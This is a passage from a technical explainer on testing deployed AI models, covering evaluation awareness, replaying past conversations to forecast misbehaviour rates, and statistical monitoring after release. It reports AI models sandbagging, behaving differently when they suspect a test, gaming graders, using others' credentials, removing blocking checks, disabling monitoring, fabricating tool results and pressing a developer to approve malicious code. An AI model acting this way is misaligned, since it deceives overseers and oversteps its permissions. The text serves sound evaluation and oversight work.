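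The same belief can therefore push scores on two tests in opposite directions. An agent that suspects it is being tested for resistance to planted instructions will do better on the browser benchmark, where resisting is the right answer, and worse on the warnings test, where it isn't. The sign of f_T − f_U depends on whether the model correctly guesses which answer the developer counts as right.

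A model can behave worse in tests than in ordinary use, and an experiment at Anthropic produced an extreme case. Qi and colleagues deliberately trained a version of Claude on flawed graded tasks that reward cheating, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*. The resulting model cheated on other graded tasks, but it behaved no worse than the ordinary model on requests unrelated to hacking, benchmarks or grading. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot, but would help once the researchers told it that its work would be graded and made the grader visible. A safety test that resembled a graded exercise would have greatly overstated how often this model misbehaves with ordinary users.

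A low score on a test of dangerous abilities is reassuring, but a model could get one by deliberately underperforming. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* uses the established term "sandbagging" for this. If this happens, the test understates what the model could help someone do.

When newer models do better on a test, sometimes nobody can tell whether they were trained better or have become better at recognizing tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that, during an AISI test, Mythos 5 pressed a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better in later tests, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explanation is right. If training explains the improvement, such behavior should also be rarer in real use, but if recognition does, it could be as common there as before.

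### Making tests harder to recognise

The most direct remedy is to shrink a_test − a_use by making tests look like real use. Williams and colleagues found that their detector relied mostly on obvious formatting cues, so there are many cues to remove. Replaying real conversations with a new model brought all three of Williams and colleagues' measures close to the rates in real traffic. Anthropic has begun to build test scenarios from real internal transcripts, supported by realistic infrastructure, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

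Some evidence suggests that realistic tests predict behaviour better. After OpenAI paused its long-running internal model, it turned the model's failures into new tests and found that improving the model's performance on them led to safer behaviour in real use. It published no figures, and it rebuilt other safeguards at the same time, so the improvement can't be attributed to the tests alone.

Test environments also become less convincing as models improve, because more capable models are better at noticing inconsistent tool responses and invented data. OpenAI warns that an environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be easy for the next to identify as a test. Developers therefore have to keep comparing test results with behaviour after release, and Hsu and Arnesen say that OpenAI is starting to directly track the gap between the two.

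### Suppressing recognition inside the model

Researchers can also leave the test as it is and weaken the model's internal representation of being tested. They do this with steering, which Angell and colleagues used to make models fail more often. To steer a model away from recognizing a test, researchers find the pattern of activations that separates tests from ordinary conversations and subtract it while the model writes. Comparing results with and without steering gives an estimate of f_T − f_U, which is missing from Anthropic's published figure for Mythos 5.2.

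Anthropic tried this on Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to the Longterm Wiki, the share of runs in which the model's output expressed suspicion of a test fell from about 80% to between 0 and 40%, depending on the version of the experiment, while misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to between 1% and 9%. The wiki is machine-written, so it is a weak source for exact numbers. If the ordinary test had been 1,000 runs with no misaligned behaviour, the rule of three would have put the upper bound on the rate of such behaviour at 0.3%, less than a third of the lowest new rate.

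Those higher rates aren't necessarily the rates in use. Steering alters the model's activations, which may cause failures unrelated to whether the model thinks it is being tested. To check for this, an experiment would also need to subtract an unrelated pattern of the same size, much as *WARP* added an unrelated line of text. Suppression was also incomplete, since suspicion still appeared in up to 40% of runs. Outside testers can use steering only if they have access to the model's internals, which Apollo Research (2026) argues they should have.

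Another approach is to train models to behave the same way whether or not they think they are being tested. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants the model to behave, asks for this consistency, and *A framework for eval awareness* discusses ways to train for it. It is hard to check whether such training worked. In one test from OpenAI's metagaming study, further training cut misaligned actions from 95.2% to 0.7% and reasoning about grading or oversight from 54.9% to 2.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had become better behaved or had only stopped writing down that reasoning.

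According to the Longterm Wiki, training aimed specifically at covert behaviour reduced o3's covert actions from 13% to 0.4%, while voiced recognition of tests rose from 2.3% to 4.5%. If o3 always said so when it recognised a test, recognition could explain at most 4.5 points of the 12.6-point improvement, but it could explain more if o3 sometimes recognised tests without saying so.

### Relying on several kinds of evidence

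Since no single remedy is reliable, developers also combine evidence from different sources. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives four arguments that its models have no undetected severe, pervasive misalignment. They draw on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, how Anthropic trained the current models, and its assessment of their alignment. Each argument alone supports only the conclusion that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", but Anthropic concludes from all four that it is "very unlikely".

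That step is sound only if the arguments can fail separately. Suppose each of four methods misses one dangerous model in ten. If the misses are independent, all four methods will miss only one dangerous model in 10,000. But if one dangerous model in 20 behaves well whenever it recognises a test, and all four methods depend on tests it recognises, they will all miss at least one in 20, which is 500 times as many. Anthropic's report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes. Evaluation awareness should weaken an argument based on the training process less than one based on the alignment assessment, because the first depends less on how the model behaves when tested.

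OpenAI combines fixed tests with observations from training and internal use, and with auditing agents that keep changing a scenario in search of misbehaviour. The audits have found models using other people's credentials to finish a task, removing checks that blocked their progress and inventing replacement records without telling the user. Like other stress tests, the audits give no failure rate, and a model might recognise their artificial settings. Internal use provides real tasks before release, but OpenAI notes that these reflect its own researchers' work and may not predict what happens elsewhere.

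## Replaying past conversations with the new model

A developer who combines several kinds of evidence can judge how far to trust the result by writing down predictions before release and comparing them with what happens afterwards. Deployment simulation, which uses an unreleased model to regenerate replies in past conversations, produces predictions that a developer can check this way.

### Judging tests by their predictions

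*Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* (Chan, 2024) proposes that regulators test how well developers can predict the behaviour of their own models. The developer submits a model with its test results. The regulator then writes further tests of the same general kind, describes them, and asks the developer to predict, without running the model, whether it will succeed at each one. A developer who does little better than chance doesn't understand how the model's behaviour carries over to new situations. The regulator might then demand more tests or stricter monitoring, or block the release.

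Chan raises several doubts about the idea. Running the extra tests may be enough, because a model that passes them all may be safe even if some results surprised its developer. If nobody can predict the results well, the scores won't separate careful developers from careless ones. Penalties are also hard to set, because underestimating a danger usually harms society more than overestimating it, but a regulator who punishes only underestimates will receive inflated forecasts. Chan suggests grading the developer's reasoning as well as the answers.

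In Chan's examination, the developer uses one set of tests to predict the results of another. A model that recognised both sets as tests could match every prediction and still behave differently in use. In deployment simulation, Williams and colleagues instead check their predictions against real traffic. They wrote in a forum post about the work that safety evaluations should be forecasts that are scored after release.

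### The five steps

Let Y be the model that people use now and X the one that the developer wants to release. The procedure that Williams and colleagues describe has five steps:

1. **Sample.** Choose user messages at random from recent conversations with Y. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. **Regenerate.** Have X write the next reply in each conversation.
3. **Audit.** Run an automated search through the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
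4. **Freeze the estimates.** Add any new kinds to the list, fix the instructions for a grader for each kind, and record the share of replies that it flags. This share, r(X → Y), is the forecast.
5. **Check.** After release, run the same graders on real conversations with X. See whether the list missed anything important, whether each rate moved in the predicted direction, and how close the forecasts were.

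Replaying past conversations tests the new model on the mix of requests the old model received in deployment, so the developer doesn't have to guess how often people ask medical questions, for example. The forecast is reliable only if people send the new model roughly what they sent the old one, and if the new model behaves in the replay as it does in use.

The check after release can't reveal the graders' mistakes, because the same graders produce both the forecast and the measured rate. A grader that misses half of all dangerous doses will miss them in both the replay and real traffic, so the forecast will look accurate even though the true rate is twice as high.

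### The study

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The conversations were with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before answering. They tracked 11 categories of disallowed content, such as hate or sexual content, and nine categories mostly concerned with misaligned behaviour, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. They used only conversations whose users allow OpenAI to improve its models with them. They also left out business accounts, temporary chats and any conversation with an attached file, so a replay of the assistant's traffic under the same rules would contain no photographs of medicine labels.

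The researchers compared the forecasts with two simpler methods. The first uses OpenAI's "challenging prompts", real prompts on which earlier models had failed. For each category, the researchers fitted a line relating the logarithm of the score on these prompts to the logarithm of the actual rate for the three earlier models. They then used the line to predict GPT-5.4's rate from its score. This method covers only nine of the categories. The second method, the previous-rate baseline, assumes that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the last one did, so it requires no testing of the new model.

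### Predicting the direction of change

It is easiest to forecast whether a kind of misbehaviour will become more or less common. In the nine categories that the challenging prompts cover, the actual rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases in 13 cases. Deployment simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of them (92%), and the challenging prompts did in seven (54%). Across all 20 categories, simulation was right for 84% of changes at least that large.

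Three of the challenging prompts' six misses concerned extremism. No model had failed on any of those prompts, so the scores were tied at zero and predicted no change, while the actual rate moved from 0.1 to 2.0, then 0.8, then 4.6 per 100,000 replies. Counting these as misses is fair, because a test that every model passes can't rank the models. But without extremism, simulation was right in nine of ten cases and the challenging prompts in seven, a much smaller lead. These counts also cover only rates that changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, and a developer can't know before release which rates those will be. Over all 27 cases, including the small changes, simulation was right 20 times and the challenging prompts 16 times.

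### Predicting the rates

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports 60 forecasts, 20 for each of the three later releases. The logarithms of the forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91, and the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. In the running example, if a forecast of 29,000 failures a day were wrong by that factor, the actual number could be as low as 19,000 or as high as 44,000. That range is about as wide as the interval from the original test of 10,000 prompts, and half of the forecasts had larger errors.

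The correlation is less impressive than it looks. Some kinds of misbehaviour are many times as common as others in every release, so any forecast that keeps them in roughly the right order will correlate strongly with the true rates. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates.

These are six of the 20 categories, in flagged replies per 100,000:

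| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Lying about tools, which includes inventing results that a tool never returned, became three times as common, and the simulation predicted this almost exactly. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The actual rate was 21 times the forecast, so at 10 million turns a day, the developer would have expected 170 cases and seen 3,520. Using GPT-5.2's old rate as the forecast would also have given too low a number, but only by a factor of about three.

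### Why it did not beat the old rates

Williams and colleagues had predicted in advance that simulation would be more accurate overall than the previous-rate baseline. It wasn't. They scored each forecast p against the K flagged replies found among N real ones:

score = −[K × ln p + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)] / N

A lower score is better, and forecasting the true rate gives the best score on average. Simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. To see whether chance could explain such a result, the researchers took the difference between the two methods' scores in each category and reversed the signs of these differences in every possible combination, about a million in all. Simulation did at least as well as in the actual result in 66% of the combinations (p = 0.66), so the data show no sign that it has an overall advantage.

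One reason is that GPT-5.4 behaved much like GPT-5.2 in many categories. Nine of the 20 rates changed by a factor of less than 1.5, and the baseline, which forecasts no change, is hard to beat there. The simulation also has biases that cause errors even when nothing has changed. It was closer to the actual rate than the baseline in only three of those nine categories, but in eight of the other 11.

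The scoring rule also matters because it gives common behaviours far more weight than rare ones. The forecast for extremism was too low by a factor of 3.5 and the one for fabricated facts by a factor of 2.5, but the error on fabricated facts counted about 40 times as much. Simulation would have had the better average if fabricated facts were excluded, and would have lost by more if lying about tools were excluded. OpenAI has since said that its grader for fabricated facts has relatively low precision, meaning that many of the replies it flags are acceptable, so the category that decided the comparison is one of the least reliable.

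The simulation did no better than the baseline on other measures either. For GPT-5.4, both had a median error of a factor of about 1.5, but the simulation's worst error was a factor of 21, against 5 for the baseline.

For a small update, a developer could forecast about as well from last month's logs as by replaying conversations. Replaying is most useful when a model's behaviour has changed a lot, because the old rates don't reflect the change. But the method occasionally makes large errors, so, as OpenAI points out, a developer who sees a large predicted increase may not be able to tell whether it is real or a fault in the simulation.

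### The registered forecasts and their corrections

Researchers preregister a study by recording their predictions and analysis methods before they see the results, so that they can't adjust either to fit. Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026. After the release they made the simulation more realistic, and on 20 April they registered new forecasts. They report that nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day. The team therefore made the April forecasts without seeing the results, but not entirely before release.

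Once they had seen the outcomes, they found two mistakes. Their estimates from the challenging prompts contained a programming error, and fixing it made that method more accurate. They had also miscopied GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Since the actual rate for GPT-5.4 was 322.3, this had made the previous-rate baseline look much worse than it was. Here are the p-values at each stage, where a small value favours simulation:

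| Stage | Against previous rates | Against challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of 6 March | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Forecasts of 20 April | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

Only the first row uses forecasts made before the release, and neither of its comparisons is statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level. The corrected comparison with the challenging prompts is significant, but Williams and colleagues caution against calling it confirmation because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. They published all three stages, so readers can see how much the results changed.

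OpenAI also published some forecasts at release. Its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) estimated that 99.9534% of replies would not violate its harassment policy, which leaves 46.6 violations per 100,000. OpenAI expected the real rate to be lower, but it was 63.4 in the sample that Williams and colleagues later graded. The more realistic simulation in April gave 36.5, which was further from the graded rate than the system card's estimate.

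### Two sources of error

A forecast can be wrong because people's conversations have changed since the sample, or because the simulated environment differs from the real product. After release, a developer can separate the two by also replaying the new model on its own conversations. For GPT-5.4,

forecast / actual rate = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / actual rate]

The first ratio compares two replays that differ only in whose conversations they use, so it measures the effect of changed conversations. The second compares a replay with real use of the same model, so it measures the effect of the environment. If changed conversations halve the forecast and the environment doubles it, the two errors cancel and the forecast is right by luck.

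The environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was generating the replies with different software from what serves ChatGPT users, a problem they say they have since fixed. This is encouraging because engineers can make an environment more realistic but can't obtain conversations that haven't happened yet. However, the study was a mild test of how changes in conversations affect the forecasts, because it covered only ordinary chat and models from one series.

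Before release, a developer can measure how much error the replay environment introduces by replaying the old model on its own past conversations and comparing its behaviour there with its actual record. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports median errors of a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. To forecast changes, OpenAI now compares a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one, so that any bias affecting both equally cancels out.

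For example, the simulated harassment rate fell 3%, from 37.6 for GPT-5.2 to 36.5 for GPT-5.4. Applying that fall to GPT-5.2's actual rate of 56.0 gives a forecast of 54.4 for GPT-5.4, much closer to the actual 63.4 than the original forecast of 36.5. Across the nine categories with published figures, the same adjustment brings four forecasts closer to the truth, leaves three about the same and makes two worse, so the biases cancel only in part.

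Forecasts from different system cards aren't comparable. OpenAI forecast harassment in 56 of every 100,000 turns for GPT-5.5, and in 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the next series. Yet when OpenAI compared the two models, it found no significant change in harassment, so most of the apparent improvement must come from changes in measurement. OpenAI also says it could not fairly check its GPT-5.5 forecasts after release because it had changed the simulation too much.

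### Rates that change during one release

Williams and colleagues also tracked the rates week by week. For the median category, the rate varied more within a single release than between one release and the next. The opposite was true for the categories with the largest changes. Changes in the conversations may explain only part of the weekly variation, because OpenAI sometimes changes a model's standing instructions and other settings while people are using it. Still, the result is a reason to replay the most recent conversations, although the study drew on a longer period to cover a wider range of uses.

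The weekly variation also limits how far ahead a forecast applies. The GPT-5.4 outcomes came from the second and third weeks after its release, but the formula for H adds up harm over a system's whole life. The study doesn't show how accurate the same forecasts would have been after six months.

### Finding new kinds of failure

In the third step, the developer looks for misbehaviour that no grader yet covers. Williams and colleagues worked out how common a new kind would have to be for an audit to find it reliably. They assumed that the audit always notices a behaviour that occurs at least ten times in the sample. They allowed for up to ten new kinds and wanted at most a 5% chance of missing any of them, which leaves 0.5% for each. The threshold is the smallest rate θ for which

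P(fewer than 10 occurrences in N replies) ≤ 0.05 / 10

With a sample (N) of about 700,000 real conversations from after release, the threshold θ is 0.00286%, the rate at which 20 occurrences are expected. A new kind of failure just below this threshold could still happen about 280 times a day in the assistant's traffic. A replay of 200,000 conversations would also need 20 expected occurrences, so its threshold would be 0.01%, or 1,000 cases a day.

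The method's weak point is its assumption that the audit never misses a behaviour that occurs ten times. The audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found nothing new, and the only evidence for the assumption is that a replay with GPT-5.1 would have exposed calculator hacking, which first appeared in that model. But calculator hacking was the most common misaligned behaviour in GPT-5.1, so finding it is little evidence that the audit would notice a behaviour with only ten examples.

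### Replaying the work of coding agents

A chat reply depends mostly on the conversation before it, but an agent may run hundreds of commands whose results depend on files, servers and websites that have since changed. Recreating all of these is often impractical, and letting an unreleased model act on the real systems could cause the accidents the developer wants to forecast.

Williams and colleagues had another language model play the part of the tools. When the agent issues a command, this simulator writes a plausible response. It works much better with four aids:

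- the record of the original session, so that a repeated command gets the same result, including any temporary breakdowns
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which the simulator can run commands safely
- a searchable collection of commands and responses from other sessions
- read-only access to network services

They tested the simulator on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex. A judge model saw the start of each session with two endings, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. Without the aids, the judge picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time. With all four aids, it picked the simulated ending 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

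Despite this result, the agent itself may not be fooled. Williams and colleagues had also improved the simulator and the judge against each other over eight rounds, so a different judge might have noticed other clues. In tests of later models, GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as the judge, picked the simulated ending 42% of the time for GPT-5.6 and 42.6% for GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal tasks with both Astra, the new model, and GPT-5.6 Sol. A grader flagged actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as disabling a monitoring system. Astra received 34 flags and Sol received 73. The gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, but there are two other reasons for caution. The grader relies on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning reveals misbehaviour less often than Sol's does. Astra also showed signs of suspecting a test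 in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions.

OpenAI gives some evidence against the second concern. When it left out every task in which either model had voiced such a suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags. Rates of reasoning about grading or oversight, a broader measure, were almost identical in the replay and in real use. But a model can recognise a test without writing that down, and OpenAI warns that simulated tool responses can reveal the test even when the task is real.

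OpenAI had a better check on the earlier replay for GPT-5.6 Sol. It predicted from the replay that Sol would take severe unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5, and it saw an increase of similar size when it monitored real internal use. This supports using the method to compare models on one company's internal coding work, which OpenAI distinguishes from outside customers' work.

### Public conversations as a substitute

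This method needs private conversations that only the developer has. To see whether outsiders could use public ones, Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The average forecast was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would have the lower rate in a category in 63.9% of comparisons, a little better than chance.

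People contributed the WildChat conversations between April 2023 and May 2024 in exchange for free use of older models. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) report in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that about 67% of the conversations in their sample had at most two user messages and 3% consisted only of a greeting. When they replayed the sample with five OpenAI models, the correlation between forecast and actual rates of misbehavior was 0.65. The forecast errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories most closely connected to agents' work, such as lying about tools, than for the others. Few people used AI agents when the conversations were collected, so replaying them rarely gives a model the chance to misbehave in those ways.

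Replaying conversations can still reveal behaviour that doesn't appear in the originals. GPT-5.1 engaged in calculator hacking on WildChat conversations about as often as in real use, although the older models in the dataset had not done so.

Outsiders usually can't see a model's full reasoning either. When Williams and colleagues hid it from the grader, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. Sheahan and Carroll found that hiding the reasoning increased the error most for concealed uncertainty, where it roughly tripled. This makes sense, because a grader can hardly tell that a model hid its doubts without knowing what they were.

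Sheahan and Carroll also replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four companies and asked GPT-5.4 to flag anything it considered misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes scenarios, and the two methods ranked them in nearly the same order. Everyday chats may therefore contain signs of how a model behaves when the stakes are high. But they suggest that Petri's overall score may instead mostly reflect ordinary faults, such as careless factual errors, and they couldn't tell which explanation was right. They also note that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models. Replacing GPT-5.4 with o3 barely changed the order, but this doesn't rule out that bias because o3 is also an OpenAI model.

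OpenAI could compare the WildChat forecasts for its own models with real traffic, but an outside auditor who replays WildChat with another company's model can't make that comparison. Both studies call for other developers to validate public datasets against their private records, which would show whether a factor of 2.44 is typical or specific to ChatGPT.

### What a replay leaves out

A replay uses real conversations of every length, which is an advantage over tests made of single messages. But the old model wrote the earlier replies in each conversation. If the new model flatters people more, they may make bolder claims in their next message, and the replay won't include that message. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns and saw no meaningful improvement in their forecasts, though they describe those experiments as preliminary. The flattery in the GPT-4o update appeared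 in individual replies, so a replay could have exposed it if a grader or the audit had looked for it. A replay could not have shown how months of flattery would change users.

Attackers cause a similar problem, because last month's conversations contain only the attacks that people tried on the old model. New features also bring new kinds of input, and Williams and colleagues say that their results are not evidence that predictions are accurate after a sudden change in what a model can do.

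A replay can also miss failures that are too rare to appear in the sample. If 700,000 replayed conversations contained no fatal advice, the rule of three would put the upper bound at about 43 cases a day, compared with 3,000 for the original test of 10,000 prompts. But a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations that seem likely to go wrong and then correcting for their overrepresentation, as the estimators for rare failures do. This method can't find a failure that only a new feature triggers, because none of the old conversations would lead to it.

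## Detecting a rise in the failure rate after release

Even a good forecast from replayed conversations covers only the first weeks after release, because traffic changes, attackers adapt and developers adjust the product. Somebody has to keep grading real replies and decide whether any rise in failures is larger than chance would explain.

Suppose the assistant in the running example sometimes invents a drug interaction. At release it does so in 10 of every 100,000 turns, or 1,000 of the 10 million turns each day. At some later point, that rate doubles. The developer grades a random sample of 100,000 turns each day. For now, assume that every grade is correct.

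### Why a daily significance test raises false alarms

At the old rate, a day's sample contains 10 failures on average, but by chance the count reaches 16 or more on about 4.9% of days, so a significance test at the usual 5% level would raise an alarm at 16. Once the rate doubles, the count reaches 16 on 84% of days, so the test would detect the change quickly. But at the old rate it would also raise about 18 false alarms a year, with a 78% chance of at least one in the first 30 days.

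Raising the threshold to 21 would cut false alarms to about one every 21 months, but smaller rises would go unnoticed for longer. If the rate went from 10 to 15, the count would reach 21 on only 8% of days, so the alarm would take 12 days on average. The test checks each day's count separately, so a week of slightly high counts would not set off the alarm.

Pooling every turn since release makes better use of the evidence, but an ordinary confidence interval is valid only at a sample size fixed in advance, as *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) points out. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) simulated 1,000 streams of yes-or-no results with a known average and recomputed an ordinary lower bound as each stream grew. The bound should exceed the true average 10% of the time, and at any single sample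 size it did. But the share of streams in which it had exceeded the average at least once soon passed 10%. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) found the same pattern in rankings of language models. When six simulated models were equally good, two standard methods erred in only 3.3% and 3.6% of cases if the results were checked once at a planned point, so repeated checking caused the extra errors.

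One repair is to divide the permitted error among the looks, giving half of it to the first, a quarter to the second and so on. Podkopaev and Ramdas found that such corrections make the bounds needlessly loose. The corrections don't account for the fact that successive looks share most of their data.

### Betting against the old failure rate

A better method treats monitoring as a game. A gambler bets that the failure rate has risen, under rules that are fair if it hasn't. A gambler who becomes rich is then evidence of a rise. This version is designed for a doubling from 10 to 20 per 100,000:

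1. Start with a stake of $1.
2. After each graded turn, multiply the stake by the probability of that result at the new rate, divided by its probability at the old rate. A failure multiplies the stake by 0.0002 / 0.0001 = 2. A good reply multiplies it by 0.9998 / 0.9999, which is a loss of about a hundredth of a percent.
3. Raise the alarm when the stake reaches $100.

If the old rate still holds, the average multiplier is

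0.0001 × 2 + 0.9999 × (0.9998 / 0.9999) = 0.0002 + 0.9998 = 1

The stake therefore averages $1 however long the game lasts, and no rule for when to stop can raise that average. If more than one gambler in 100 reached $100 and stopped there, the average would exceed $1. So the chance of a false alarm is at most 1% over the whole life of the system, however often the developer checks. Statisticians call this result Ville's inequality. If the permitted chance of a false alarm is α, the threshold is 1/α.

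An e-value is a quantity, like this stake, that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true. An e-process is a running e-value that keeps this property no matter when the developer stops the test. Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas (2025) note in *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests* that e-processes can reproduce every valid test of this kind.

The argument requires only that, given everything that has happened so far, the chance of failure on the next turn is at most 10 in 100,000, so the turns need not be independent. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) bases its monitor on a hypothesis of the same form, which allows the inputs to change as long as the risk stays under its limit.

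### How long the alarm takes

At the new rate, the developer expects 24 failures in 120,000 graded turns. The stake would then be about $103, just enough to trigger an alarm. At the old rate, there would be about 12 failures, and the stake would have shrunk to 2.5 cents.

The detection delay, the number of uses between the rise and the alarm, follows from how fast the stake grows. Let p be the old rate and q the new one. At the new rate, the logarithm of the stake grows on each turn by an average of

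information per turn = q × ln(q/p) + (1 − q) × ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)]

For a doubling from 10 to 20 per 100,000, this is about 0.0000386. The alarm needs the logarithm to reach ln(1/α), which is 4.6 for α = 0.01, so

delay ≈ ln(1/α) / information per turn = 4.6 / 0.0000386 ≈ 120,000 graded turns

Agrawal and colleagues prove that no test with the same limit on false alarms can have a shorter average delay. The game above comes close to this minimum. Its average delay is between 119,000 and 137,000 turns, because the last failure usually raises the stake somewhat above $100. Individual delays vary widely, with a standard deviation of nearly 90,000 turns.

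The delay depends strongly on the size of the rise. These figures all start from 10 per 100,000 and use the same α, with a game designed for each new rate:

| New rate per 100,000 | Graded turns until the alarm | Failures among them |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2,450,000 | 294 |
| 15 | 430,000 | 64 |
| 20 | 120,000 | 24 |
| 100 | 3,300 | 3 |

Being stricter about false alarms costs much less. Cutting α from 1% to 0.01% only doubles the delay.

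At 100,000 graded turns a day, the doubling in the failure rate takes about 1.2 days to detect. In that time the assistant handles 12 million turns in total and invents about 2,400 drug interactions. A developer who had released the model to only 1% of users and graded every turn would have detected the doubling just as fast, after about 24 invented interactions.

A rise in the rate of a rarer failure takes proportionally longer to detect. Suppose the assistant gives fatal advice once in every 10 million turns, or once a day, and this rate doubles. Each turn provides a thousand times less information, so the alarm needs 120 million graded turns. That is 12 days of the assistant's entire traffic, during which about 24 people receive the advice. A grader that wrongly flags one good reply in 1,000 would also flag 120,000 good replies in that time, and people would have to sort through them to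 find the 24 with fatal advice.

The table is also for a gambler who bets on the right new rate. If the gambler bets on a doubling, the stake tends to grow only if the true rate exceeds about 14.4 per 100,000. A lasting rise from 10 to 12 has only about an 8% chance of ever setting off the alarm. The usual solution is to divide the $1 among several gamblers who bet on rises of different sizes, and to raise the alarm when their combined stakes reach $100. Using four gamblers adds at most about 30% to the delay for a rise that one of them has bet on.

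### Tracking the average since release

Betting also yields a confidence sequence, a running interval that stays valid however often one looks at the data. Each possible failure rate gets its own gambler, who starts with $1 and bets that this rate is wrong. The interval contains the rates whose gamblers have not yet reached $100. With 99% probability, it contains the true rate at every look.

Podkopaev and Ramdas use confidence sequences to compare a deployed model with its test results. Their concern is that many distribution shifts are harmless, and an alarm at every change would waste time and money. Their method therefore tracks the loss itself, such as the share of wrong answers:

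1. From labelled test data, compute an upper bound U on the model's failure rate before release.
2. Choose a tolerance, the increase that the developer is prepared to accept.
3. After each labelled result in use, update a lower bound L on the average failure rate since release, using a confidence sequence.
4. Raise the alarm when L exceeds U plus the tolerance.

The chance of a false alarm is at most the sum of the chances that each of the two bounds is wrong. The method doesn't assume covariate shift or any other particular kind of change. The labels may arrive late, but this delays the alarm.

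The alarm was tested on a network that recognizes handwritten digits, using images distorted in various ways. An increase of 10 percentage points in the error rate counted as harmful. Only moving the digits within the image, which looks harmless to a person, consistently set off the alarm. In a second experiment, on photographs with three levels of artificial fog, only the thickest fog consistently set it off.

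An imprecise test before release makes the monitor less sensitive. The assistant failed on 29 of 10,000 test prompts, and the upper end of the 95% interval for its failure rate was 0.42%. If the developer uses that as U, the failure rate has to rise by about 45% before an alarm becomes likely, even with a tolerance of zero.

### Rises that begin late

The average failure rate since release also reacts slowly to a late change. Suppose the rate of invented drug interactions stays at 10 per 100,000 for 100 days and then doubles. If the developer's limit is an average of 15, the average takes another 100 days to reach it, however many turns the developer grades. The betting game has a similar problem, because after 100 ordinary days the gambler has almost nothing left to bet.

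The remedy is to bring in new gamblers as time goes on. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, generalize two classic procedures that do this. One of them, the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, sends in a new gambler with $1 at every step and adds up all the stakes:

today's total = today's multiplier × (yesterday's total + 1)

If each step is a day with 100,000 graded turns, a day with 10 failures multiplies the total by about 0.05, and a day with 20 failures multiplies it by about 48. Two days in a row with 20 failures each therefore raise the total from almost 0 to over 2,000. The other procedure, CUSUM, replaces the sum in brackets with the larger of yesterday's total and 1.

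A detector that starts a new test every day and runs forever will eventually raise a false alarm. Its guarantee is therefore a minimum average run length, the expected time until the first false alarm if nothing has changed. With an alarm threshold of 365, the average run length is at least 365 days. The doubling would then typically take two or three days to detect, whether it began in the first week or the second year. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) notes that some methods limit the false-alarm rate instead, but often take longer to detect a change.

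Shin and colleagues' method doesn't need a formula for how the data vary. In one example, they monitored the margins by which the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team won or lost, assuming only that no margin would exceed 80 points. Set to run for at least 1,000 games on average before a false alarm, the method detected the team's improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned.

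### Monitoring with few human grades or none

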